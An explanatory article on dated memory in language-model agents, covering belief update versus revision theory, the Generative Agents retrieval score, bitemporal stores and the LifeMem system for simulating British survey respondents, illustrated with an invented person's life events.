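# Time-Stamped Memory in Language-Model Agents and the Consistency of Their Beliefs over Time

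## What a dated memory is and what consistent belief updating requires

A language-model agent with a time-stamped memory stores dated records about a person, or about its own past activity, and looks up some of them before answering a question. Developers build such agents to assist the same user for months or years. Social scientists use them to simulate people, asking the agent to fill in a questionnaire as a particular person would and comparing its answers with that person's actual answers. In both uses, it matters whether the agent's beliefs change correctly as records accumulate. Here, an agent believes that someone lives in Bristol if its answers commit it to that, regardless of what happens inside the model.

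### From a language model to an agent with a memory

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It produces whole sentences by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. A large model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts as the model predicts tokens in an enormous body of text. The text that a user supplies is called the prompt. Models can answer questions because the most likely continuation of a question is usually its answer. For example, after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability.

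The context window is all the text a model can draw on while producing a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. Most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens. Information outside both the window and the model's parameters does not affect the response, so last year's conversation has no effect today unless a program puts it back into the prompt.

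An agent is a language model plus the components that let it act over time. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists reasoning, planning, perception, memory and tool use as typical components, and divides memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns recent events into candidate records. Evolution integrates these into the store, where the program may merge duplicates, resolve conflicts or delete records. Retrieval fetches the records that look useful for the current task, and the model then answers with their text in its context. In the simplest designs, evolution does little more than append new records to a list, where they stay.

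Retrieval commonly relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a small distance between two embeddings suggests that the texts are closely related. The program computes an embedding for the question, compares it with the embedding of every record, and copies the few closest records into the prompt. Some designs, such as Generative Agents (2023), combine embedding similarity with recency and importance. Comparing embeddings does not check whether a record is still true.

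### One person in three formats

Anna, an invented person, started work as a nurse in Leeds in 2016, married in 2018, began cycling to work in 2019, divorced in 2022, injured her knee in 2023 and signed a lease on a flat in Bristol in 2025. It is now 2026, and someone wants a model to answer questions about her, or to answer as her. There are three common ways to tell the model who she is.

| Format | What the model receives | What it keeps | What it loses |
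|---|---|---|---|
| Static profile | "A nurse in her thirties, divorced, with a degree, living in Bristol" | Anna's situation on the day someone wrote the description | The marriage, Leeds, the order of events, any sign that the description has aged |
| Flat input | One row: sex = female, job = nurse, marital status = divorced, region = South West | The same variables for thousands of people, so that a statistical model can learn which ones matter | Whatever has no column: the bicycle, and probably the knee |
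| Event archive | Six dated lines, from "2016: started as a nurse in Leeds" to "2025: signed a lease in Bristol" | The order of events, the gaps between them, details that no questionnaire foresaw | Everything that nobody recorded as an event |

Regression and tree models usually take the flat input. Regression gives each variable a weight and adds up the results, while tree models sort people by one variable after another. The flat input can include history. Many social surveys return to the same people every year or two, in rounds called waves, and an analyst can add a column for Anna's marital status at every earlier wave, or for the years since her divorce. With enough columns, the row can hold much of the information in the archive. A comparison between an archive and a regression therefore depends partly on how much history the analyst included in the row, and outperforming a regression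 that was given little history shows little about the value of dates.

The archive has its own weakness because it lists changes, while most questions are about states. No line gives Anna's present employer or how she now gets to work, so the agent has to assume that each state lasts until something changes it. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), a survey of how AI programs represent events, calls this default *inertia*. Inertia gives a sensible answer about Anna's profession, since nothing in the six lines suggests that she gave up nursing. But it gives an implausible answer about the bicycle, because it implies that she cycles from Bristol to a hospital in Leeds.

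### Retrieval, full history and training

All six lines fit into the prompt, so the model can read the lease alongside the cycling. Retrieval starts to matter when the archive grows to thousands of records, because the choice of records can then determine the answer. If the question is how Anna gets to work, a search by embedding similarity will probably rank "began cycling to work" first, since the records about the knee and the lease resemble the question much less. If only the top record enters the prompt, the model can't detect that anything is wrong.

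Placing the full history in the prompt avoids that failure and is feasible for many published tests. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, measured the length of the usual benchmarks and found that LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, contains about 20,000 tokens and MemBench about 100,000. Both fit inside a window of 128,000 tokens, so a good score on either may reflect a model's ability to read a long prompt more than the quality of any memory system. Only tests well beyond the window, such as the version of LongMemEval with over a million tokens, require an outside store. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, and *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) presents a memory engine whose short retrieved selection outperformed the full history.

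Training on the history differs from both. The developer fine-tunes the model, adjusting its parameters on text about Anna, and afterwards her past need not appear in the prompt. In Jiang and colleagues' definition of agent memory, by contrast, retrieved text influences the answer while the parameters stay fixed. Anyone can read, check and delete a dated line in a prompt, but fine-tuning spreads the change across millions of parameters and leaves no such line.

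Some systems combine dated memory with additional training. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) describes LifeMem, which gives each simulated person a demographic profile, a store of dated life events, and an adapter (a small set of extra parameters for that person alone). At every wave, LifeMem trains the adapter on new and replayed events, adds the new events to the store, and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. If such a system does better than a profile alone, the improvement could come from the dated store or the adapter, and finding out which requires a test that switches the parts off one at a time.

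### Five requirements

"Temporally consistent belief updating" covers at least five properties, and most of the confusion in comparing results comes from treating a score on one as evidence about another.

*Current-state accuracy* is the ability to answer with what is true now. Anna presumably lives in Bristol, since she signed a lease there. An agent that says she lives in Leeds shows stale recall, because it uses a record that is no longer true. An agent that retrieves both cities and reports both, or picks one at random, shows contradictory recall. *MoM* (2026) gives an example of stale recall in which a runner asks for a personal best over five kilometres. A retrieval-based memory typically returns 27:12, because an early message states that time as a plain fact. The newer time, 25:50, appears only in passing in a later message about something else, so that message resembles the question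 less.

*As-of accuracy* means correctly answering questions about what was true at a given time, such as whether Anna was married in 2020. She was, but a program that replaced "married" with "divorced" in 2022 has destroyed the evidence of that, even though it is right about the present. It also can't restore the earlier record if the news of the divorce was false. *MoM* raises this objection to overwriting too.

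*Propagation* means carrying a change through to other beliefs that depended on the old fact, such as the belief that Anna cycles to the hospital in Leeds. No record says that she stopped, and the lease mentions neither a bicycle nor a job. Researchers in older branches of AI called this the ramification problem, and *Reasoning About Action and Change* illustrates it with a light switch. Flipping the switch lights the bulb, the bulb lights the room, and someone can now sit there and read. Instead of writing "makes reading possible" into the description of the switch, one can state the general law once (in a lit room one can read) and let the program derive the rest. A language model has absorbed many such laws in training, surely including the one that people do not cycle two hundred miles to work, but whether it applies them when it reads the lease is an empirical question.

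How a store records a belief affects what happens to it when the reason for it no longer holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both expect the Liberal Party to back a steel subsidy and Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, to vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob believes that the party will back the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if her party does. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob no longer does, although they started with the same expectation about her vote. Similarly, "Anna cycles to work" stands alone, like Abe's belief about Smith, while "Anna cycles to work because the hospital is two miles from her flat" includes a reason, so an agent can see that it needs reconsidering if she moves. An agent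 that writes its conclusions back into the archive without their reasons loses that link.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recounts that the truth-maintenance systems Jon Doyle introduced in 1979 stored the justification for each belief and, when an assumption changed, revised whatever depended on it. The hard part is getting the dependencies right. If Anna moves to Bristol, there is reason to doubt earlier beliefs about her commute, but not the belief that she is a nurse. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), which proposes a memory of this type for language-model agents, concedes that wrong judgements about dependency can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

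The three requirements so far treat beliefs as held or not held. *Coherent revision* concerns degrees of belief. An agent's confidence should change in the direction, and by the amount, that the evidence warrants. For example, its estimate of the probability that Anna will be cycling to work in a year's time should fall when it learns of her knee injury, and fall further for a torn ligament than for a bruise. The estimate should rise again on news of a full recovery, while the divorce alone should hardly change it. Probability theory supplies rules for the size of these changes. An agent can follow them perfectly and still be wrong about Anna, because the rules keep its estimates consistent with one another but do not supply the facts.

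*Fidelity to human change* applies to simulation. Suppose the real Anna, interviewed at each wave, rated the importance of marriage at eight out of ten in 2018 and at four in 2023. The simulated Anna's rating should also fall, at about the same time and by about as much. Checking this requires the real Anna's answers, because reasoning about the archive can't establish how she changed.

Making a simulated person's beliefs more coherent can make the simulation less faithful to that person. The psychologist Ward Edwards reported in 1968, from experiments with bags of red and blue chips, that people shift their estimates in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. If Anna is like Edwards's subjects, she will still overestimate her chances of cycling after the injury. A simulation that cut the estimate by the correct amount would reason better than she does but represent her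 less accurately. Real respondents also forget things and contradict what they said two years earlier. A model that stands in for Anna in a survey may have to copy all of these failings, though an assistant that arranges her travel should copy none of them.

### Correcting a record and recording a change

Suppose that in 2022 the archive receives a new message that Anna is not married. She may have divorced, or the 2018 wedding may never have taken place and someone entered it by mistake. In both cases she is not married today, but she was married in 2020 if the message reflects a divorce and not if it corrects an error.

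Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon made this distinction central to the theory of belief change in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). *Update* changes a knowledge base because the world it describes has changed. Their example is an instruction to increase Joe's salary by 5%. *Revision* adds new information about a world that has stayed the same. The dominant theory at the time, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, offered one set of rules for every adequate revision. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set would be adequate, and that the AGM rules must be drastically modified to describe update.

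An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the time a belief refers to matters. Someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book, she can rightly conclude that there is no magazine. If she instead hears that somebody has since put a book on the table, she should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may be there too. "There is a book on the table" is true in both cases but supports different inferences. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence. The original "one or the other" then holds at time 1. The first report adds "book at time 1", which together with the original rules out a magazine at time 1. The second adds "book at time 2", which has no bearing on what was on the table at time 1.

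Friedman and Halpern take this idea further in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. They argue that revision requires the truth of the statements to stay fixed, even if the world changes. "The block is on the table" can be true today and false tomorrow, but adding "at time 0" makes its truth permanent. They found that when every undated statement in a system is replaced with a family of dated ones, update comes very close to satisfying the AGM rules for revision. The remaining technical requirement is that the agent be able to rank all possibilities in a single order of plausibility.

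This result is the best theoretical argument for a dated archive. An undated note that Anna is married becomes false in 2022, and some program has to find and fix it. The record "2018: Anna married" stays true through the divorce and the move. Among dated records, a change just adds a line, and only a correction produces a contradiction. But people ask questions in the present tense, such as "Is Anna married?", and the agent must still work out the current answer from the dated records. The archive therefore moves work from storing records to answering questions. The formal theory does not offer a program that can simply do this work, because exact revision by the AGM rules is computationally intractable in the worst case, as Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM*.

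Each record also needs more than one date. *Event time* is when something was true in the world, and *record time* is when it entered the archive. If Anna first mentions her 2022 divorce in a conversation in 2024, the event time is 2022 and the record time is 2024. She was divorced in 2023, but an agent asked about her marital status that year would reasonably have answered that she was married. *Time and Space* (2026) makes the same distinction with a cancelled trip. "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" is a question about record time, while whether the trip was still planned on a given day is a question about event time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a search that takes an event time and a record time, and returns the facts that held at the first according to what the store contained at the second.

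Keeping both dates lets a store record changes and corrections differently. A divorce in 2022 ends the marriage in that year. If the marriage was a clerical error, the store withdraws the record on the day the error is discovered and no longer shows a marriage in any year. This works only if someone enters the event time correctly, which is not certain. In the store that *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes, the date for when a fact held typically comes from the conversation in which it came up. Anna's 2022 divorce, which came up in 2024, would then have 2024 as both dates, and the agent would believe she was married throughout 2023.

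A message does not always reveal whether the world has changed or the earlier belief was wrong. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* questions whether the two can always be distinguished. In its example, a reasoner who expected a bird called Tweety to fly and finds that it does not may suppose that Tweety has since broken a wing, or that the wing was broken all along. Similarly, if Anna remarks in 2026 that she does not cycle to work, the 2019 record could be out of date or could have been wrong from the start. A change is more likely, but its date remains open. Friedman and Halpern observe that update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense always explains a surprise by a recent event, because it prefers histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This would mean that Anna gave up cycling just before she mentioned it. The archive holds two better explanations,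 a knee injury in 2023 and a lease in 2025, but an agent can use them only if they reach the prompt.

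## Generative Agents (2023): a dated log searched by recency, importance and relevance

The usual way of searching a dated archive comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 characters in Smallville, a game world resembling The Sims. A language model (the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT) decided what each character did and said. The researchers wanted behaviour that an observer would find believable over several days, and prompts describing only the present moment did not produce it. For example, given a student's background and the current time, the model had him eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

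The characters needed a record of their past, but the full record did not fit in the context window and could distract the model. Summarising it produced bland answers. When asked what she was passionate about, Isabella, who works in the village café, talked about collaborations and cleanliness. When the program instead selected a few relevant entries from the record, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

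### The log and the score

Each character has a *memory stream*, a log of events that the program only adds to. Each record contains a sentence in plain English, the time it was created and the time the program last retrieved it. The first records come from a paragraph of biography, and after that the program stores whatever the character perceives. In the lecture slides *Architecting Generative Agents*, Park (2024) shows a log in which one line reads "2023-02-13 22:48:20: The chair is empty" and a line about Giorgio playing the piano appears three times in a row. Because the log contains so much trivia, good answers depend on retrieving the right records.

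The program scores every record on three measures. *Recency* starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the record was last retrieved, so it halves in just under six days. *Importance* is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program creates the record. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush on a date 8. *Relevance* is the cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of the record and the query.

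Because the three measures have different ranges, the program rescales each of them so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The prompt includes as many of the highest-scoring records as fit. Because of the rescaling, each record's score depends on the other records, so the most relevant record gets a 1 for relevance even if it has little to do with the question.

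### The bicycle and the knee

Suppose someone asks in 2026 how Anna will travel to work, and the program ranks her six records. The original decay rate suits a game that lasts two days. Over a year, it would reduce recency to less than a billionth of a billionth, so after rescaling the newest record would get 1 and all the others almost 0. The example therefore applies the factor of 0.995 per month and assumes that the program has not retrieved any of the records since creating them. The importance and relevance scores are invented, and all scores are rescaled and rounded.

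| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.5, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016: started as a nurse in Leeds | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2018: married | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2019: began cycling to work | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.15 |
| 2022: divorced | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2023: injured her knee | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
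| 2025: signed a lease in Bristol | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

With equal weights, the injury scores 1.5 and the cycling 1.3. The injury is 0.4 higher on recency and 0.5 higher on importance, but 0.7 lower on relevance. If the other two weights stay at 1, cycling ranks first once the weight on relevance exceeds about 1.3. The last column uses weights from *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), which adapted the score for coding agents. Its weights are 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance, which put cycling first by a wide margin.

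If the prompt has room for three records, equal weights select the lease, the divorce and the injury. A model could reasonably infer from these that Anna takes the bus, although none of them mentions that she ever cycled. The other weights select the cycling, the nursing job and the divorce, and the model would almost certainly answer that she cycles. The same archive can therefore produce a current or a stale answer, depending on the three weights the developer chose.

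The divorce makes the top three in both cases despite a relevance of zero. This happens because Generative Agents adds the scores, so an off-topic record can still rank high if it is recent and dramatic. LifeMem instead multiplies by its time decay.

### What the timestamps do

Recency measures how long ago the program last used a record, which may have little to do with when the event happened. Suppose someone asked yesterday whether Anna owns a bicycle, and the search fetched only the 2019 record. That record describes a seven-year-old habit, but its recency jumps to the top of the scale. Under equal weights, its total rises to 2.0, while the lease falls to about 1.6 and the injury to 1.4. This is arguably realistic for a game character, because people also find it easier to recall what they thought about yesterday, but it can keep outdated records ranked high in an agent that should know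 how Anna travels now.

A timestamp does not mark a record as expired. Old records sink in the ranking whether or not they are still true, so the 2016 record of Anna's profession, which probably still holds, gets the lowest recency score of all. The program has no field for an end date and never checks one record against another. It keeps a current state for places but not for facts about people. Each character has a map of the rooms and objects it has seen. The map goes out of date while the character is elsewhere, and the program updates it when the character returns.

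In the example prompts that Park and colleagues print for reacting to events and for drawing conclusions, the current time appears at most once and the memories are undated sentences. An agent that received "Anna began cycling to work" and "Anna injured her knee" in this form could not tell which came first. If the prompt showed the date of each record, the model might work out which record supersedes which. This would be an easy fix, because the archive already stores the dates.

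### Reflections

A log of observations does not include the conclusions an agent could draw from them. With only such a log to draw on, a simulated student called Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. He chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often, although the two barely talked. Park and colleagues therefore had the program write *reflections*, general statements that the model infers from several records.

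Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The program shows the model the 100 latest records and asks which three high-level questions it could answer from them. It searches the log for each question, shows the model the results, and asks for five insights, with the numbers of the records that support each one. The program adds each insight to the log as a new record with pointers to its evidence, so later searches can return it and later reflections can build on it. Klaus chose Maria when he had reflections that they both cared about research.

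Suppose that in 2021 the model had written a reflection that Anna keeps fit by building exercise into her working day, citing the 2019 cycling record. After the injury and the move there is little reason to believe this, but the reflection stays in the log and can still be retrieved into the prompt like any other record. Its pointer to the cycling record preserves the reason for the belief, as Doyle's truth-maintenance systems did, but nothing in the design uses the pointer to reconsider the belief. Checking whether the evidence is true would not be enough, because the 2019 record is still true and only the assumption of inertia has failed.

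The damage is limited because reflections do not replace the observations they are based on. The original observations avoid the losses that repeated rewriting can cause, and later reflections can draw on them again. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which profiled several memory designs, also found that searches of this design mostly returned verbatim observations rather than reflections. However, when a search returns both an observation and a reflection based on it, the model may count one event twice.

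### The evaluation

After two days of game time, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters with 25 questions about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflections. Each of 100 paid judges watched a replay of one character's life, could read its entire memory stream, and received one question from each category. For each question, the judge ranked five answers from most to least believable. Four came from versions of the program with access to different kinds of memory, and the fifth came from a crowdworker who had studied the same character and answered in its voice. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings using TrueSkill, a relative of the Elo system in chess.

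| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. If Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's standard settings, the full design would rank above the version without reflections in about 70% of direct comparisons, and above the version without memory in more than 90%. The gap of eight standard deviations they report between the full design and the version without memory sounds larger than it is, because those standard deviations measure uncertainty in the ratings. They would shrink with more judges even if opinions stayed just as divided.

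About half of the total gain came from giving the agent its observations, which is good evidence that an event archive makes a character more believable than a short prompt alone. If anything, the test understates the benefit, as Park and colleagues point out, because all the versions answered from a history that the full design had produced. The crowdworkers are a weak benchmark, though, and the paper does not present them as the best that people can do.

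The experiment did not compare the full retrieval score with versions that used similarity alone or left out recency or importance, so the ratings can't show that the three-part sum is better than a simpler search. *Measure Before You Manage* later compared its adaptation of the score with four other ways of managing a coding agent's memory, counting how often the agent needlessly repeated a tool call. The adapted score averaged 0.75 repeats per task, against 1.125 for a rule that favoured the newest material and 0.25 for the best alternative. With only eight tasks, none of the differences was significant.

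Believability also differs from the five requirements for consistent beliefs. An outdated answer can still be believable, since a real nurse might well cycle to work. None of the 25 questions tests whether a character notices that a fact it once knew is no longer true, and few facts had time to become outdated in two days.

Several of the recorded errors nevertheless concern memory. Rajiv, a painter, said he had not been following the local election closely, although he had heard that a neighbour called Sam was standing. Tom retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but not the record of hearing about the party, so he knew what he would do there but was unsure whether it was happening. Characters rarely invented whole events, but they did embellish. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which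 nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. That detail came from the model's training data, so improving the archive would not remove it.

Park and colleagues also ran all 25 characters together for the two days. News of the party spread from Isabella to twelve others, all of whom had a record of hearing about it. Five of the twelve came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had a conflicting commitment, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go. Those four had the invitation in their logs, but it had not changed their plans, which is a failure of propagation.

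Isabella's tastes changed because she rarely refused other characters' suggestions. They kept proposing events for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and tends to make it agreeable. Researchers using a simulation to track how people's opinions change would have to rule out this kind of drift.

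### What later systems kept

According to the survey in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the 2023 score, and nearly all later work has refined or replaced one of its components. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), presents the score as the standard design and has students add a fourth term that favours unpleasant memories. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, still adds the three terms but can match records by keyword or by place and time as well as by meaning.

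Developers have often changed how recency is measured. *AURA* (2026), an agent design that also keeps reflections and plans, counts recency from the time of the memory itself, as does the simulation library Mesa-LLM. Under that rule, yesterday's question about the bicycle would not make the 2019 record count as more recent. Mem0, a company that sells memory software, instead boosts recently accessed records.

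The importance rating has changed less. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 22 memories with those of 73 people and found them within one standard deviation of the human average, so a model can judge fairly well how much an event matters when it happens. It is harder to predict how much the event will matter later. A twinge in Anna's knee might deserve a 2 on the day and an 8 once it proves to be a torn ligament. *MEMOIR* (2026) criticises existing systems for fixing a record's importance when they write it instead of revising it based on later retrievals.

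None of these adjustments marks a fact as expired. Some later memory stores in the survey by Sheverev and colleagues therefore give each fact a second date, which records when it stopped being true.

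## LifeMem (2026): simulating British panel respondents from fifteen waves of life events

LifeMem does not record end dates either. Its records come from a survey in which the same people answer many of the same questions every year, so a newer answer often supersedes an older one, but nothing in the store marks the older one as out of date. The survey also provides real people's answers over many years, which two days in Smallville could not. Hexi Wang and colleagues, who presented LifeMem in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* in August 2026, could therefore compare the simulated people with the respondents they represent.

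### Profiles exaggerate group differences

"Identity essentialism" means treating the members of a social category as if they shared an underlying nature. A model that reads "retired, low income, left school at 16" may give the same answer for everyone who fits that description, based on what it associates with such people. To look for this, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the demographic profiles of 2,000 World Values Survey respondents and had it answer the survey in each person's place. They then divided the respondents into three groups by socioeconomic status and measured how strongly the answers clustered by group.

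LifeMem uses the silhouette score to measure how well status groups separate people's answers. For each person, let *a* be the average distance between their answers and those of the rest of their group, and *b* the average distance to the nearest other group. The person's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. An average near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means that the groups overlap. Real respondents scored −0.02 and simulated ones 0.19, so status is somewhat informative about a simulated person's answers but hardly informative about a real person's. A score of 0.19 still leaves a lot of overlap, and the test uses only one model and one way of grouping people. The test also makes separation likely, because the profile states the class, income, education and household finances on which the status groups depend.

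Newer models have the same problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to American surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The ratio was highest for GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model they tested. Its answers varied less than half as much within each party as people's did.

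### From questionnaire to archive

Understanding Society has interviewed members of British households about once a year since 2009. Wang and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the 14,104 people present in all of its first fifteen waves. People who stay in a survey that long probably lead more settled lives than those who drop out, so the sample may understate how much people change. The researchers ran the same tests on 100 participants in Add Health, which has followed a cohort of American adolescents through six waves since 1994.

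A keyword-based program sorts the survey questions into demographic questions, which supply a fixed profile; life-event questions, which supply the archive; and evaluation questions, which it reserves for testing. The British survey has between 37 and 89 life-event questions per wave, or 919 over the fifteen waves. GPT-3.5 rewrites each answer as a sentence. For example, the answer "Never" to a question about trouble sleeping becomes "You have never had trouble falling asleep or staying asleep." The archive keeps each sentence with its embedding, its wave number, and the original question and answer, and it never deletes anything.

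Many of these records describe states rather than events, such as how often a teenager has headaches, which is among the life events from Add Health. Repeated reports of states make the archive less dependent on inertia than Anna's six lines, because yearly answers about her commute would show when she stopped cycling. But these reports can conflict even when each was true at the time. Someone who slept well until wave 3 and badly by wave 9 has one record of never having had trouble sleeping and another of having it often.

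A wave number also gives only an approximate date. According to Understanding Society's *Main Survey User Guide* (2026), interviews for a single wave can take two years, so consecutive waves overlap. Wave 11, for instance, includes interviews from both 2019 and 2020, so one person's answers may predate the pandemic while another's come from the middle of it. Each person's interviews are about a year apart, however, so the order and spacing of their records are reliable.

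### A dated store and a trained adapter

To answer a question, LifeMem ranks the person's records by

score = similarity × exp(−0.105 × waves elapsed)

where similarity is embedding similarity. A record from the current wave keeps its full similarity. After one wave the multiplier is 0.90, and after ten it is 0.35, so a ten-year-old record must resemble the question almost three times as closely as a new one to rank level with it. Unlike the sum in Generative Agents, this product ranks a recent but irrelevant record low, and age counts from the wave of the answer, not from the last retrieval.

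LifeMem puts the five highest-scoring records in the prompt. If the survey asked the same question every year, the latest answer comes first, but earlier answers may well fill the other four places. The model would then need dates to make sense of them, but LifeMem, like Generative Agents, apparently uses dates only to choose the records. The prompt templates in the appendix list the records under "Relevant life experiences" with no slot for a wave or a year, and the survey prompt does not give the current year. A record's text contains a date only if the original answer did.

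The profile makes this worse because it never changes. By wave 15, the prompt can combine a person's job and household from fourteen years ago with an event from last month, and nothing in the prompt shows which is newer.

LifeMem's second memory is each person's LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which adds a small correction to some of the model's large weight matrices. LifeMem replaces each such matrix *W* with *W* + 2*BA* and trains only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain 65,536.

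At each wave, training resumes from the previous wave's adapter and makes two passes over the new events. For each event, the model trains on two tasks, giving the person's actual answer to the survey question and reproducing the event as a first-person sentence. Training on new material tends to erase what the model learned earlier, so the program also replays a few randomly chosen earlier examples at half weight.

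The agent answers a wave's evaluation questions only after storing and training on that wave's events, so it already has many of the person's other answers from the same interview. The test therefore measures how well LifeMem fills in missing answers, which is easier than predicting next year's answers.

### Four measures of likeness

All four measures compare 100 agents with 100 people as populations, and lower is better on each.

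*KL divergence* compares the share of people who chose each option with the share of agents who did. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add a billionth to every count. As a result, the measure mostly reflects how many people gave answers that no agent gave. For example, an option chosen by 10 of 100 people adds about 0.23 to the divergence if one of 100 agents also chooses it, but 2.3 if none does. Agents without even a profile all receive the same prompt and give the same answer, so they score about 15.

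The *within-group gap* is the difference between people and agents in the probability that two members of the same demographic group answer differently. The *entropy gap* compares, for the whole population, how evenly people's and agents' answers are spread over the options.

The *change score* (transition-distribution JS divergence) compares how often people and agents give each pair of answers in successive waves, such as "no" followed by "yes". It ranges from 0 to about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Wang and colleagues could calculate it only for the British survey, using 50 questions that appear in all fifteen waves. They say the aim is to track changes of opinion, but most of these questions concern circumstances such as housing, employment, income and caregiving.

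The experiment used three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each set to always choose its most probable answer. The table gives the British results on two of the measures. *Random Event* adds five random records to the profile, *Event RAG* adds five that the program retrieves from the person's own archive, and *Full History* adds as many recent records as fit.

| Method | KL, Llama | KL, Ministral | KL, Qwen | Change, Llama | Change, Ministral | Change, Qwen |
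|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 7.15 | 6.83 | 5.32 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| Profile with a warning against stereotypes | 8.15 | 8.77 | 6.02 | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.336 |
| Random Event | 5.57 | 4.73 | 3.78 | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.347 |
| Event RAG | 5.29 | 4.33 | 3.55 | 0.365 | 0.469 | 0.339 |
| Full History | 4.93 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 0.363 | 0.353 | 0.320 |
| LifeMem | 3.45 | 1.97 | 2.69 | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.306 |
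| LifeMem without the adapter | 5.09 | 3.85 | 3.42 | 0.359 | 0.384 | 0.341 |
| LifeMem without the event store | 4.76 | 2.44 | 3.28 | 0.361 | 0.344 | 0.324 |

LifeMem has the best score in every column. Compared with the profile alone, it cuts KL divergence by 49% to 71%, but the change score by only 6% to 14%. With Ministral, the improvement in the change score is not statistically significant. The simulated people also remain too alike. The simulated chance that two members of a group disagree was off by an average of 35 to 38 percentage points with the profile alone and 23 to 29 with LifeMem.

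The American results are similar for Llama and Ministral. With Qwen, LifeMem was not significantly better than Event RAG or Full History on any of the three measures available, and those two methods had slightly smaller within-group gaps.

### Five records from a stranger's life

Random Event lowers KL divergence nearly as much as Event RAG. With Llama, five random records reduce it by 1.58 and five retrieved records by 1.86. Random Event's reduction is 85% of Event RAG's with Llama, 84% with Ministral and 87% with Qwen.

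Adding Random Event's records makes the population's answers much more realistic, even though the appendix says these records are sampled from *other* agents rather than from the respondent's own life. A woman in Leeds, for example, might receive one man's redundancy and another man's bad back.

The way KL divergence is calculated probably explains much of this. Foreign records make each prompt different, so a few agents choose options that none of them chose before, which lowers the divergence sharply. Invented material also helps somewhat. Another baseline, SimVBG, has the model expand each profile into a life story without any further facts about the person, and it achieves 46% to 80% of Event RAG's gain.

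Wang and colleagues compare Random Event with LifeMem and conclude that a person's own history is important. But LifeMem also has an adapter, so that comparison changes two things at once. Comparing Random Event with Event RAG is a fairer test. In the British data, this comparison attributes about 15% of the improvement in KL divergence to a person's own records. Their share is larger for the within-group gap in the British survey (37% to 45%) and for KL divergence in the American one (22% to 47%).

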